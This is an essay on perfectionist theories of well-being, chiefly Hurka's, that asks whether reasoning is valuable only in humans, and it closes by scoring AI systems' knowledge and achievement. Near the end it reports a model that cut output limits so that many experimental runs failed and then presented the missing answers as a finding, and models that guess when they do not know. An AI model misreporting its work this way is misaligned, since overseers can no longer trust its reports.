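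If Setiya is right, we can say that the human astronomer is doing well for a human and the alien badly for an alien, but not that either has the better life. Korsgaard reaches a similar conclusion in *Animal Selves and the Good*, for a different reason. She holds that everything good is good for someone, so it makes almost no sense to rank humans above other animals, though some things may matter more to beings with more unified selves. Someone who could educate either a human child or an alien child would then have to choose on grounds other than which child would have the better life. Some people will welcome this conclusion, but it is a problem for Hurka, who wants perfectionists to promote an overall quantity of perfection, which they can't add up without a common scale.

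#### The dog that does geometry

In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) imagines that we discover a self-conscious, autonomous animal with an unusual genetic make-up. He thinks most people would recognise that it had a higher moral status than other animals, perhaps as high as a human person's. Moral status and the good life are different subjects, but the example also tests perfectionism. Suppose the animal is a dog from an ordinary litter who learns to read, enjoys geometry and makes plans for next year.

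Suppose one dog could do geometry. Other dogs can't, so the capacity for it isn't essential to dogs, and the own-kind principle implies that her proofs add nothing to how good her life is. They might even make it worse, if she spends time on them that she could have spent running and tracking. The same proofs by a schoolgirl would be an excellence. The human-only principle doesn't imply that the dog's geometry is worthless, because it doesn't apply to dogs. Here, unusually, the own-kind principle gives a less plausible result even though it covers more beings.

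McMahan is arguing against the claim that all humans have a high moral status because it is the nature of humans to reason, even if some individuals can't. He replies that a trait that is typical of a kind but not essential to it isn't part of every member's nature. He also shows how such arguments can make an individual worse off. Suppose all humans have original sin and deserve hell unless Jesus saves them, except one woman, whom God created without it and who has never heard of Jesus. If we judge her by what is normal for her kind, she deserves hell too. Most people would expect a just God to consider what she is actually like. It seems equally unfair to ignore the dog's reasoning because other dogs can't reason.

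Groll and Lott would probably deny that she is still a dog. They discuss a tiger that can run at 150 miles an hour and another that can do philosophy. The speed is good for the first tiger, but only because it helps with hunting and eating, which are already part of a tiger's way of life. Philosophy doesn't help in that way. If the second animal still has a tiger's form of life, they argue, it is absurd to think philosophy is good for it. If its capacities have changed enough for philosophy to be good for it, it is no longer a tiger but what they call a "phiger".

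This is hard to apply to the dog. She has dog parents and a dog's body, and on the view of species as lineages she is certainly a dog. Groll and Lott instead base an animal's form of life on general statements of the sort Michael Thompson studied, such as "the tiger has four legs". But if an animal can lose a leg and still be a tiger, we need to know why gaining the ability to reason should make it something else. They could say that gaining reason is a more radical change, though they admit that there may be no general account of how radical a change must be to have this effect.

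If the dog does belong to a new kind, she is its only member, and her own capacities are the only evidence of its nature. The own-kind principle would then imply that reasoning is good in her because she can reason. This is much closer to the capacity reading.

### Anything that can reason

The capacity reading gives the intuitive result for the dog and for both mathematicians. Developed rationality is good in each of them, whatever their species. Gilabert defends a broader view of this sort, a revised perfectionism that covers all valuable capacities. On this view, a person's good consists in developing and exercising her valuable features, in some suitable order over her life. These features don't have to be essential to humans, unique to humans or shared by all humans. Gilabert states the view for human beings, but the reasons for dropping the appeal to human nature apply just as well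 to other beings.

Gilabert offers two tests for whether a capacity's value depends on human nature. One is whether it would still be good for someone to develop the capacity if another person lacked it. One person should develop her reason even if someone else has none. The other is whether we might have reason to acquire a capacity we lack, such as a cat's night vision or a dolphin's sonar. Sonar can't be part of human nature, so on Hurka's theory it would be good only as a means to something else. Gilabert can say that using it well might be good in itself.

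Despite these advantages, Gilabert has to decide from the start which capacities are valuable, and can't leave this to an investigation of human nature. He accepts this and calls the theory evaluative all the way down. A perfectionist who follows him can no longer appeal to human nature to explain why reasoning is valuable, though whether human nature ever explained this is a separate question.

The principle about rationality also doesn't cover the body, so a perfectionist who thinks a healthy heart is good in itself needs another principle. The remaining view is close to broad perfectionism, though the two could still disagree about a being that had knowledge without having reasoned to it. If someone could be born knowing chemistry, a broad perfectionist could value her knowledge in itself, but on the capacity reading it would matter what role her own reasoning played.

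Another difficulty arises when someone loses a capacity. Visak and Balcombe encounter it when they apply Daniel Haybron's theory that welfare consists mainly in emotional flourishing and success in projects central to one's identity. They suggest judging each individual only by the aspects of the self that she has, so that a newborn doesn't count as badly off for lacking a moral character. But they notice that losing the potential for one of these aspects then isn't a harm in itself, because the standard changes with the individual.

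The capacity principle has the same structure. If a brain injury destroys a woman's ability to reason, the principle no longer applies to her, so she has no score rather than a score of zero. The solution is probably to measure the loss over her whole life. If she gains 60 units of perfection a year, losing 40 years of reasoning deprives her of 2,400 units. This works if we add up her yearly scores, but not if we average them over only the years in which she could reason.

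### Valuers

Dorsey proposes replacing x with "valuer". This version has the form of the own-kind principle but works like the capacity reading, because any being that can value things belongs to the kind. The relevant valuing is for one's own sake, as when a woman values a good dinner or her career. Someone who values the *Mona Lisa* only as part of our shared heritage doesn't value it in this way.

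A valuer flourishes when her evaluations are coherent and the things she values come about. If some things are more fitting to value than others, her flourishing also depends on whether her evaluations are appropriate. Dorsey thinks it doesn't matter how the things she values come about. If a woman wants to hear the last movement of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony and doesn't care how, she flourishes equally whether she goes to a concert or her husband puts on the record.

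The proposal handles trivial properties well, because it implies that making fires isn't good for someone who doesn't care about it. It also explains the value of idle pleasures, which perfectionists tend to overlook. In Dorsey's example, P. G. Wodehouse's character Bertie Wooster spends a restful afternoon at his club throwing cards into a top hat. This hardly develops his rationality, but he values it, and it seems to do him some good.

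However, Dorsey has to give up much of what attracted people to Hurka's theory, because knowledge and achievement are no longer good in themselves. The woman who spent ten years mastering Babylonian law while wishing she were doing something else would gain nothing from it if she didn't value it. The alien's astronomy would be good for her only if she valued it or it helped her value well. Dorsey denies that this makes the view a desire theory, because valuing something differs from wanting it and because a person can value the wrong things.

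#### Why not agents?

Green and Brink take the relevant kind to be responsible agents, which also avoids the problem about Neanderthals. Dorsey considers their view an improvement on the traditional theory, but points out that it no longer has anything to do with being human.

Dorsey mainly objects that Green and Brink show only that we are responsible agents, and we are many other things too. The category of agents seems well suited to a theory of moral responsibility, but we still need a reason to think it determines what is good for us. By contrast, valuing something for one's own sake is obviously connected to one's own good. Dorsey also appeals to Railton's condition, which already connects a person's good with her attitudes.

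These arguments are good if perfectionism is about what is good *for* someone, a question Hurka rejects. If we ask instead what makes someone's life excellent, the ability to examine one's own aims seems a better candidate than getting what one values. A woman whose husband puts on the right record is fortunate, but she hasn't done anything excellent. Choosing between agents and valuers therefore depends partly on whether perfectionism is a theory of excellence or of well-being.

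Dorsey's view also doesn't cover small infants, or cats if they can't value things in this sense. Each group needs its own category. For cats, Dorsey suggests "predator", "domestic animal" or "being that can feel pleasure", and leaves the choice open. Perfectionists who give up species as the relevant kind have to find categories for the beings left out, whatever they replace species with.

### One theory for cats and people

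Eden Lin argues in *Welfare Invariabilism* (2018) that the same theory of welfare is true of every being that has welfare. Lin grants that the number and variety of these beings make it natural to expect otherwise, but denies that their differences support separate theories. If Lin is right, many current theories of welfare are false.

The same theory of well-being can apply to cats and people even though different things are good for them. A cat does well by chasing string and catching birds, whereas its owner needs friends and worthwhile projects. A hedonist can hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for either of them, and that cats and people enjoy different things.

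The own-kind reading also offers one theory for everyone, because the same formula yields different goods for different natures. But this kind of unity is fairly easy to achieve. Someone with five unrelated theories for five species could combine them by saying that each being's good is whatever the theory for its species implies. Lin's thesis excludes nothing unless there is some limit on what counts as a single theory.

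As a theory of welfare, the human-only reading fails Lin's test, because it isn't true of cats. The capacity reading fails too if it is the whole theory, since a cat that can't reason may still be doing well or badly. But a perfectionist can add that pleasure is good in any being that can feel it. She then has one list of knowledge, achievement and pleasure for every being, and cats differ from people only in how much of the list is available to them.

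Evolution gives us a reason to prefer a single list. If beings that can reason had one sort of good and beings that can't had another, somewhere among our ancestors a mother and child would have had almost the same mind but entirely different goods. On a single list, rationality can add almost nothing to a being's good at first and more as it grows, so no generation marks a sudden change.

### A human enhanced step by step

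The same problem can arise within one life. Suppose a woman has a series of operations that improve her memory and reasoning and slowly rebuild her body. With the eleventh operation, she stops being human and becomes a member of a new kind. No human could have more than 100 units of knowledge, but members of the new kind could have 1,000. With these invented figures, and considering only her knowledge, the readings give these scores:

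| Stage | Knowledge | Human-only | Own-kind, as a share of the kind's maximum | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operations | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| After ten operations | 90 | 90 | 90% | 90 |
| After eleven operations | 95 | No score | 9.5% | 95 |
| After twenty operations | 400 | No score | 40% | 400 |

On the human-only reading, her score disappears at the eleventh operation, although she knows more than she did the day before. Suppose the only other people score 50 and 60. The operation then lowers the total from 200 to 110 and the average from about 67 to 55. A perfectionist who wanted to promote human perfection and considered only these figures would have a reason to prevent the operation, even though it would make nobody more ignorant.

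It isn't clear that an operation could make her stop being human. If *Homo sapiens* is a lineage, she belongs to it because of her parents, and surgery can't change who they were. The human-only principle would then always apply to her. But if engineers built an exact copy of her after the twentieth operation, the principle wouldn't apply to the copy, because it would have no human ancestors. The copy would therefore have no score, even though it would know everything she knows and reason as well as she does.

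Oderberg (2014), in *Could There Be A Superhuman Species?*, argues that an embodied species superior to humans is metaphysically impossible. He prefers to classify organisms by their appearance, structure and characteristic functions rather than by ancestry, just as we don't classify hydrogen by how it arose after the Big Bang. If he is right, a series of operations could make the woman extremely clever, but it couldn't make her a member of a superior embodied species, with a standard of its own.

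If she can change kinds, the own-kind reading gives her a new standard. Measured against what her new kind can achieve, her score falls from 90 per cent to 9.5 per cent, just as an excellent human swimmer would be poor by the standards of dolphins. Her score doesn't fall if we count units of knowledge instead, provided that rationality is essential to both kinds. But if rationality is essential only to humans, and the new kind could have existed without it, her knowledge no longer counts at all.

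Groll and Lott would reject any comparison between the first and last rows of the table. They accept that many enhancements, such as better eyesight or even the ability to fly, could be good for people if they helped with other parts of a human life. But they think we can judge such changes only while the rest of the form stays fairly stable. If a change is radical enough, the result is a different individual, so it makes no sense to say that the change was good for the person who underwent it.

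They add that human form could change greatly over time, like the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced it plank by plank. In a gradual series of operations, each one might be good for the woman by the standard of the form she has at the time. If she were still the same individual after twenty good changes, one would expect the whole series to have been good for her. Groll and Lott can deny that she is the same individual, but the own-kind reading then needs a point at which the original woman ceased to exist, and the gradual process doesn't seem to have one.

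On the capacity reading, her score rises with her knowledge whether or not she is human, and her copy has the same score. If Dorsey is right about valuers, she also keeps her score when her species changes, but it rises only if she gets more of what she values or becomes better at valuing.

The capacity reading makes the series easy to score partly because it leaves so much out. Groll and Lott point out that loving someone requires an openness that also leaves us vulnerable to grief. Suppose the fifteenth operation removes her grief by removing her ability to love, and leaves her with more time for physics. If only rationality is valuable, this could be an improvement with no loss. On his broader version, Gilabert can count the loss of love as a loss, but only because he can include love among the valuable capacities. Hurka's list doesn't include love, so keeping his account of human nature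 wouldn't by itself give her a reason to refuse the operation.

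## Whether human nature explains why reasoning is good

One way to choose among the three readings is to ask why reasoning well is good in human beings. If it is good because rationality is essential to humans, we have no reason to expect it to be good in beings to whom rationality isn't essential, even if they reason as well as we do. If it is good because of what reasoning is, its value has no obvious connection with our species, and we would expect it to be good in other beings too.

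Von Kriegstein distinguishes two ways to defend the perfectionist principle. A direct argument gives reasons to accept that developing human nature is good. An indirect argument starts from things most people consider good, such as knowledge and achievement, and supports the principle on the grounds that it explains why they are good.

### The appeal of developing what we are

Hurka's 1993 book begins by arguing directly that the ideal of developing "what makes us what we are" is attractive in its own right, without deriving it from anything more basic. He thinks the ideal is better off without the other doctrines that earlier perfectionists attached to it. Aquinas, for example, held that goodness and being are really the same, so a person who develops her nature also gains in being. Shea and Kintz (2022) report in *A Thomistic Solution to the Deep Problem for Perfectionism* that Hurka asked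 what moral guidance this doctrine could add, and saw no reason to keep it if it added none.

Von Kriegstein grants that the ideal of a "truly human life" is familiar and that people don't usually resist it at first. Kauppinen (2023), in *Telic Perfectionism and the Badness of Pain*, finds a similar thought in the old US Army slogan "Be all you can be!". But the slogan may appeal to us for reasons unrelated to essence. A gifted violinist who never practises isn't all she can be, yet playing the violin isn't essential to being human. Her case seems a pity because she could do something worthwhile and doesn't.

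### Dorsey's test

In *Three Arguments for Perfectionism*, Dale Dorsey tests whether being essential to humans adds anything, by itself, to a property's value. If we learned that a tendency to hypothermia was essential to humans, we wouldn't start to think that hypothermia was good in itself. The same goes for mortality. *Problems for Perfectionism* describes the worry as a lack of "theoretical pressure" to accept that such properties are good.

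Nobody is tempted to call freezing good, but people do disagree about whether a torturer's pleasure in his work is good. Someone who thinks pleasure is good feels some pressure to say that even this pleasure is good in a way. In *The Best Things in Life*, a review of Hurka's 2011 book of the same name, Kraut quotes Hurka as leaving open that the torturer's pleasure is good to some degree, though its badness outweighs this. Kraut thinks this pleasure gives no reason at all in favour of what the torturer does.

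A perfectionist could reply that hypothermia and mortality are the wrong sort of property. Bradford holds that perfectionist capacities are capacities to engage in activities, and freezing isn't an activity. But von Kriegstein gives a harder example, in which we find out that a central human capacity is to discriminate against people we perceive as outsiders. Discriminating is an activity, and people can become very good at it. He suspects that few of us would conclude that it was worth doing for its own sake, and that most would doubt the perfectionist principle instead.

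These examples suggest that being essential isn't enough to make a property worth developing. But being essential could still add to the value of properties that are already valuable. We can check this by reversing Dorsey's test. Suppose we learned that rationality was not essential to humans, as Kitcher's evolutionary argument implies. If being essential added to the value of reasoning, we should then think that understanding physics is worth less than we thought. But it would be strange for a physicist to think less of her work because of a discovery about what defines her species.

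The reversed test is more relevant to non-human minds, because it concerns rationality itself. If reasoning would be just as valuable in us after we found that it wasn't essential to us, it is hard to see why it should be less valuable in a dog just because it isn't essential to dogs.

#### Refining an ideal that is already plausible

Hurka's defenders can say that he never inferred a property's value just from its being essential. He starts from an ideal that many people find plausible and looks for the best account of what "human nature" means in it. We refine other moral principles in the same way. Most of us think that people should keep their promises, and the exception we make on reflection for promises made at gunpoint doesn't show that promises have no moral weight.

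This is a fair answer to the charge of cheating, but it matters where the refinements come from. We can explain the exception by what makes promises binding, since a promise binds people who give it freely. A perfectionist has no such explanation if she leaves discrimination out of human nature only because it isn't worth developing. The life condition doesn't exclude it either, because people must be alive to discriminate against others. Her argument would be circular in the way George Sher warned against.

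Von Kriegstein thinks it would make sense for someone already convinced of the ideal to revise her account of human nature until it fits the ideal, but he doubts that many people are so convinced. For the rest of us, the ideal needs other support.

### One explanation for many goods

The indirect argument supports perfectionism by showing that it can explain beliefs about what is good. Suppose a woman believes that knowledge, achievement and friendship are good in themselves but that owning a large car isn't. If she wonders what the good things have in common, a perfectionist can answer that they all develop human capacities. Bradford considers this explanation the main advantage of perfectionism over its rivals.

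Von Kriegstein objects that perfectionists get a plausible list of goods only by adjusting the theory to produce it. Pleasure, for example, doesn't seem to develop any part of human nature. A perfectionist can deny that pleasure is good, but this makes her list less plausible. She can add pleasure as a separate good, as Hurka did, but then human nature no longer unifies the list. Or she can revise her account of human nature until it includes pleasure. But if perfectionists would keep revising their theory until it gave the right list, the list is no evidence that the theory is true.

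#### Why unity may not be enough

Even if all good things did develop human capacities, that might not be what made them good. Bradford calls this the Deep Problem. Similarly, every film a woman loves may last less than two hours, though she doesn't love any of them for being short. Perfectionists can describe what the goods have in common, but they also need to explain why developing human capacities is good.

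Bradford's main answer is that every theory of well-being faces the same problem. Hedonists can't explain why pleasure is good either, and all explanations stop somewhere. Perfectionists are therefore in the same position as their rivals, but how far the value of reasoning extends still depends on where their explanation stops. An explanation that stops at the development of human nature accounts for the value of reasoning only in humans, while one that stops at knowledge and achievement could also apply to other minds. If we are more confident that knowledge is good than that developing our essence is, we lose little by stopping at knowledge and achievement.

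Some philosophers look for a more basic explanation than human nature. Bradford considers Nozick's suggestion that the basic value is organic unity, an idea Hurka traces to Hegel and F. H. Bradley. A whole has organic unity when its parts are very different but closely connected, as when a few laws explain thousands of facts. Bradford sets the suggestion aside because few philosophers accept the theory behind it. If the suggestion were right, reasoning would be good because it organises beliefs and aims, which it could do in any mind that had them.

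Shea and Kintz return to the doctrine that Hurka discarded. On their account of Aquinas, a thing that exercises a power characteristic of its kind becomes more completely a thing of that kind, and this fullness of being is the same as goodness. A cheetah running at seventy miles an hour is a more complete cheetah than one lying in the grass. This would explain why developing human nature is good, but it would explain equally well why developing a cheetah's nature is good, so it supports the own-kind reading, not the human-only one. The doctrine also depends on which powers are characteristic of a kind, a question Shea and Kintz leave open.

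### The part that success plays

Von Kriegstein's other objection concerns knowledge and achievement, the two goods that perfectionism seems best able to explain. Both require success, which a person can miss through bad luck however well she exercises her capacities. In his example, two equally outstanding women submit equally strong applications to the University of Southern California in successive years. The university accepts one and rejects the other only because it reserved an unusual number of places for women's rowing recruits the year she applied. Only one has achieved something, although both exercised their capacities equally well. Knowledge raises the same problem, since a careful detective may reason perfectly and still accuse the wrong man if the evidence misleads her.

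A perfectionist could accept that success adds nothing to the value of what the detective and the applicants did. Von Kriegstein thinks this is the perfectionist's best reply, but that it has a serious drawback: it implies that the Wright brothers' years of work would have been worth just as much if their aircraft had never flown.

Hurka's book suggests another answer, that humans are "essentially situated" in the world, so successful relations with it are part of developing our nature. But the rejected applicant is just as situated in the world as the accepted one. Sher and Bradford propose instead that our capacities have built-in goals. Someone who wonders whether it is raining is trying to find out the truth, so theoretical rationality aims at truth. Von Kriegstein finds this convincing, but notes that true belief is less than knowledge. Also, someone who reaches a capacity's goal hasn't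 necessarily exercised that capacity better than someone who misses the goal through bad luck.

Kauppinen avoids this last difficulty by changing the account of flourishing so that people flourish when they realise the aims implicit in their capacities. Exercising the capacities well isn't enough. If two people reason equally well about how to make a room-temperature superconductor, but impure materials ruin one of the attempts, the person who succeeds flourishes more on his account. Success therefore counts towards flourishing, but the aim of getting things right comes from reasoning, not from being human, since an alien astronomer working out when a comet will return has the same aim.

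### Prinzing's two levels of explanation

In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Prinzing argues that perfectionism answers a different question from other theories of well-being. Suppose a prestigious journal publishes a philosopher's paper, and he asks why this is good for him. "Because it fulfils your nature" is a poor answer. A hedonist would say that it pleases him, a desire theorist that he wanted it, and many others that it is an achievement. Prinzing calls the theories behind these answers first-order. Prinzing thinks perfectionism is a second-order theory, which explains why being pleasant, or being an achievement, makes anything good for a person.

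If perfectionism is a second-order theory, which explains why certain things are good for a being, it is compatible with all the first-order theories, which say what those things are. A hedonist can say that people are basically subjects of experience, and that such beings do well when their experiences are good. Someone who values achievement can say that people are rational agents, who do well when they succeed in their aims. Eden Lin, who defends a single theory of welfare, argued that perfectionism cannot be used to show that different theories are true of different beings, because perfectionism would itself be a single theory true of them all. Prinzing replies that a single second-order theory could support one first-order theory for people and another for dogs.

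Prinzing supports the view by pointing out that we often appeal to a thing's nature when we say what is good for it. We think rose bushes do well when they flower and wolves do well in packs, and it would be odd if our own nature made no difference to our good. He also discusses people who object when parents refuse treatment for a child's deafness, even if the child would grow up happy in a deaf community. He thinks they are assuming that hearing is part of human nature. But they may just think that music is worth hearing, in which case they could want the child to hear it even if most humans couldn't.

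Prinzing's proposal still faces Dorsey's test. If we turned out to be discriminators by nature, a second-order perfectionist would have to explain why success in discriminating wasn't good for us. The proposal is most convincing when the nature is already somehow connected to value, as an agent's nature is to success.

Prinzing thinks that we are biological organisms, emotional beings, rational agents and social beings, and that each of these natures explains a different good. These natures aren't species, either. If a woman's success is good for her because she is a rational agent, success is good for any other rational agent for the same reason. His view has the form of the own-kind reading, but for reasoning it gives much the same results as the capacity reading.

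### How far Hurka gave up human nature

Hurka gradually moved away from human nature in his work. He recalls in *On Normative Ethics* that his first thesis at Oxford was almost entirely about grounding the good in human nature. His doctoral thesis was split between this idea and the moral theory that would result from it, and the 1993 book was mostly about the theory. By the time of *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001), he counted pleasure as a good alongside knowledge and achievement. In *The Best Things in Life*, he discusses five goods (pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship) and allows that there may be more.

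Kraut describes Hurka's argument for one of these goods, benevolence. It compares an imaginary world where everyone is selfish with one where people are somewhat benevolent. The selfish world has better weather and less disease, which makes the two equally pleasant. Most of us would still prefer the benevolent world, so Hurka concludes that pleasure isn't the only good and that benevolence is good too. Kraut doubts that this shows benevolence to be good *for* the benevolent person. But the argument doesn't rely on any claim about what is essential to humans.

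In *On Normative Ethics*, Hurka also says that he still finds the ideal of developing human nature intuitively appealing and stands by his account of knowledge and achievement. But he is "more sceptical about grounding the good in human nature", and more inclined to think that knowledge and achievement are "best valued on their own". He doesn't claim to have refuted the view that human nature explains why they are good.

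One reason is his doubt, described earlier, that studying the best explanations of human behaviour would identify the right properties. Another is that human nature doesn't explain some goods. Aristotle thought that developing our rationality requires virtue, but Hurka replies in *Value Theory* that a cruel plan may exercise as much rationality as a kind one. Human nature also doesn't seem to explain why pain is bad, since a person in pain can still develop her nature.

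Hurka also came to distrust what he calls foundational theories, which justify everyday moral judgements by appealing to a different and supposedly deeper subject, such as evolutionary biology or what rational people would agree to. He thinks such arguments rarely succeed without assuming their conclusions. His own earlier view was largely foundational, because it appealed to ideas about human nature that are far from what people have in mind when they think understanding is worth having.

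Hurka now prefers structural theories, which explain our judgements by more general principles on the same subject, such as the match between mind and world that knowledge and achievement share. In the Oxford lecture (Hurka 2024), he accepts that an intrinsic good should have a fairly simple rationale, and looks for one in the elements of knowledge. A justified belief has value because the person holds it for good reasons. A thermometer can be as reliable as a careful observer, but he doesn't think the world is much better for containing reliable thermometers. Unlike a thermometer, a person who forms a belief because the evidence supports it exercises rationality. This explanation doesn't require rationality to be essential to the person.

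Bradford thinks Hurka's later approach gives up too much. Perfectionism loses its most attractive feature if it no longer unifies all the goods, and a structural analysis may not be worth much if nothing supports the view it analyses. In *Value Theory*, Hurka answers the complaint about unity by saying that a theory should unify goods where it can, but not by ignoring goods that seem clear, and that the facts about value may not be simple. Bradford's demand for a foundation is reasonable, but human nature would satisfy it only if it explained why the goods are good, and Dorsey's test casts doubt on whether it does.

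Kraut's criticism suggests that Hurka may at least need to say more about capacities. If a complex plan is enough for achievement, someone who carefully took apart every building in the world and saved the materials would achieve a great deal, even if doing so served no purpose. Kraut thinks chess and hockey are worth playing because they develop abilities inherent in the human mind and body. He may be right that the value lies partly in the abilities. But he admires a good chess player for her mental agility, which would seem just as worth developing in a player who wasn't human.

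### What is left for each reading

If Hurka's direct argument succeeds, reasoning is good because it develops what makes us what we are. An alien could say the same about developing her own nature, so this would favour the own-kind reading. A defender of the human-only reading would need a further reason why only the human essence confers value, and the argument doesn't include one. The capacity reading would be mistaken, because reasoning would have no value in a being to whom it wasn't essential.

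Human nature might instead be only a convenient summary of what is good in human lives. The human-only reading could then be true in the way that "copper conducts electricity in France" is true. It would correctly describe what is good in humans but give us no reason to expect something different in other beings. The own-kind reading would lose its support, since we can't infer what is good for cheetahs from a summary of human goods.

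The capacity reading is the natural one if reasoning is good in itself, as Hurka is now inclined to think knowledge and achievement are. Dorsey's test, its reverse and Hurka's structural approach all support this conclusion. Hurka mentions that people who value human pleasure may come to value animal pleasure by analogy, and someone who values human knowledge could likewise extend that judgement to other minds.

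The analogy could fail if the value of reasoning depends on something else that humans have, such as the ability to enjoy it. Mill, as Hurka interprets him, thought that reading poetry has no value for someone who takes no pleasure in it. If the same is true of reasoning, a mind that enjoyed nothing would gain nothing from its knowledge. But this would be because it lacked pleasure, so a human who enjoyed nothing would gain nothing either.

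## Scoring an artificial mind on the human scale

If developed rationality is good in any being that has it, as the capacity reading implies, then Hurka's measure should apply to artificial systems as well as to people. To use it, we would have to know what a system believes and intends, and how its beliefs and intentions fit together. Most tests of AI record only whether a system gave the right answer or finished a task. These results are enough for a rough estimate, but they leave out much of what the measure covers.

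### Beliefs or only outputs

An encyclopedia contains more truths than any of its readers knows, but it has no beliefs, so it has no knowledge in Hurka's sense. A large language model is a program that developers train to predict text and then adapt to answer questions and carry out tasks. Before we can score one, we need to decide whether it is more like a reader, who has beliefs, or an encyclopedia, which only contains truths.

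In 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues compared language models to parrots that string together likely words without understanding them. If the comparison is right, a model that writes "the earth orbits the sun" has no belief about the earth. It would write the opposite just as fluently if someone asked it to play a medieval astronomer. An actor could do that too, but she has her own beliefs about the earth when she is off stage, and a sceptic can doubt that a model has any beliefs apart from the roles it plays.

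Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) are more positive, concluding in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing systems plausibly have beliefs and desires. They apply philosophers' accounts of belief to language agents, which are programs that use a language model to record events, make plans and choose what to do next. Such an agent might store the sentence "the shop closes at five" and therefore set off at four. Some philosophers hold that believing something means having an internal representation of it that guides action. Others hold that it means being disposed to act as if it were true, and others that a being has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour. On all three accounts, the agent seems to believe that the shop closes at five.

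This argument depends on the system behaving fairly coherently. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes two tests of this. In one, researchers compared what models said they preferred with what they chose while moving around a virtual environment. The two matched better for some models and conditions than for others. In the other, researchers gave models a questionnaire about matters such as autonomy and purpose in life, then reworded it without changing its meaning. The answers generally changed with the wording, though not entirely at random. But the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing*, a research project that shares its title with Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper, reports that several independent measures of a model's apparent pleasure and pain agree more closely in larger models.

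These findings concern preferences and feelings. A model could, like many people, give unstable answers about its purpose in life and stable ones about chemistry, so the experiments do little to weaken the case that models have beliefs about the world. They weaken the case for intentions more, because a model could hardly organise years of work around an aim that changes with the wording of a question.

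#### Whether the theory requires consciousness

Hurka's measure doesn't mention consciousness. A geologist still knows her geology when she is asleep, and even when awake she is conscious of very little of it, but she is conscious some of the time. The philosopher John Searle held that a state can be a belief only if its owner could in principle become conscious of it. If he was right, a system that could never be conscious would have no beliefs and therefore no knowledge. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, argue that a system could have wellbeing without being conscious.

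Hurka's theory does require beliefs held for reasons, as his remark about thermometers suggests. A model that withdraws an answer when someone points out a flaw in the evidence comes much closer to this than a thermometer does, and it could do so whether or not it had experiences. A perfectionist could still add a separate condition that only conscious beings can have good lives. An unconscious machine would then have no score at all, however much it knew.

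### Knowledge

If some AI systems have beliefs and intentions, and the theory does not require consciousness, then their knowledge of mathematics is impressive. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below any given point can stray from its expected value. In October, OpenAI had released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's model fully solved 63 per cent of them and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

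These results do well on extent, which is how far the content of a belief stretches. Only 21 per cent of OpenAI's results are counterexamples, and most of the others establish something general. Some of the results also support one another, as dominance requires. One proof, which relies on two other new results from the release, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Four more papers in the release cite a theorem about the zeta function, which is the subject of the Riemann hypothesis.

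The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to score. It consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof are correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If we treated each line as a belief that explains the next, Hurka's simple rule would give the proof about 145 trillion points. That score is absurdly high, mostly because the rule is biased towards long chains.

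The lines of a proof need not be anyone's beliefs, and one step can follow from another without being explained by it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that Alpöge posted a four-page note and the code but no paper, so someone could be certain that the hypothesis is true without seeing why. If the system that helped find the proof can pick out the proof's main ideas and use them on other problems, it deserves a high score for dominance. If it can only reproduce the code, it knows one very important truth but explains little with it.

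#### When models guess

Language models also know facts about law, medicine, history and much else. Hurka's measure rewards variety, so this breadth should count strongly in their favour. But some leading models often guess when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy. Yet Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Artificial Analysis calls this percentage the "hallucination rate".

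The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all its answers. Suppose a model answers 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly. At a rate of 59 per cent, it would give wrong answers to 236 of the remaining 400 and decline to answer 164. Some models guess less often. In an October 2026 article on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the same firm reported a rate of 11 per cent for that model and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

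A wrong guess doesn't directly lower a score on Hurka's measure. An unjustified false belief has no value, but it doesn't reduce the value of other beliefs. If the 600 correct answers are all knowledge, a model that guesses wrongly on 236 other questions knows as much as one that declines to answer them. But some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses, which aren't knowledge. And if a model presents guesses and well-supported answers with equal confidence, it is less clear that it holds the well-supported ones because of the evidence.

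Also, a guess might not express a belief. A quiz contestant who says "Lima" because there is no penalty for a wrong answer doesn't believe that the answer is Lima. If models guess in the same way, the rate measures a habit of speech and is weak evidence of what they know. Overall, the best models probably know more truths, of more kinds, than any human does, but it is much less certain how well they understand them.

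### Achievement

The best evidence about practical rationality comes from giving AI systems real work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

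The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first results, from October. The best models met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee, but they still failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

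In November, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they scored nearly the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

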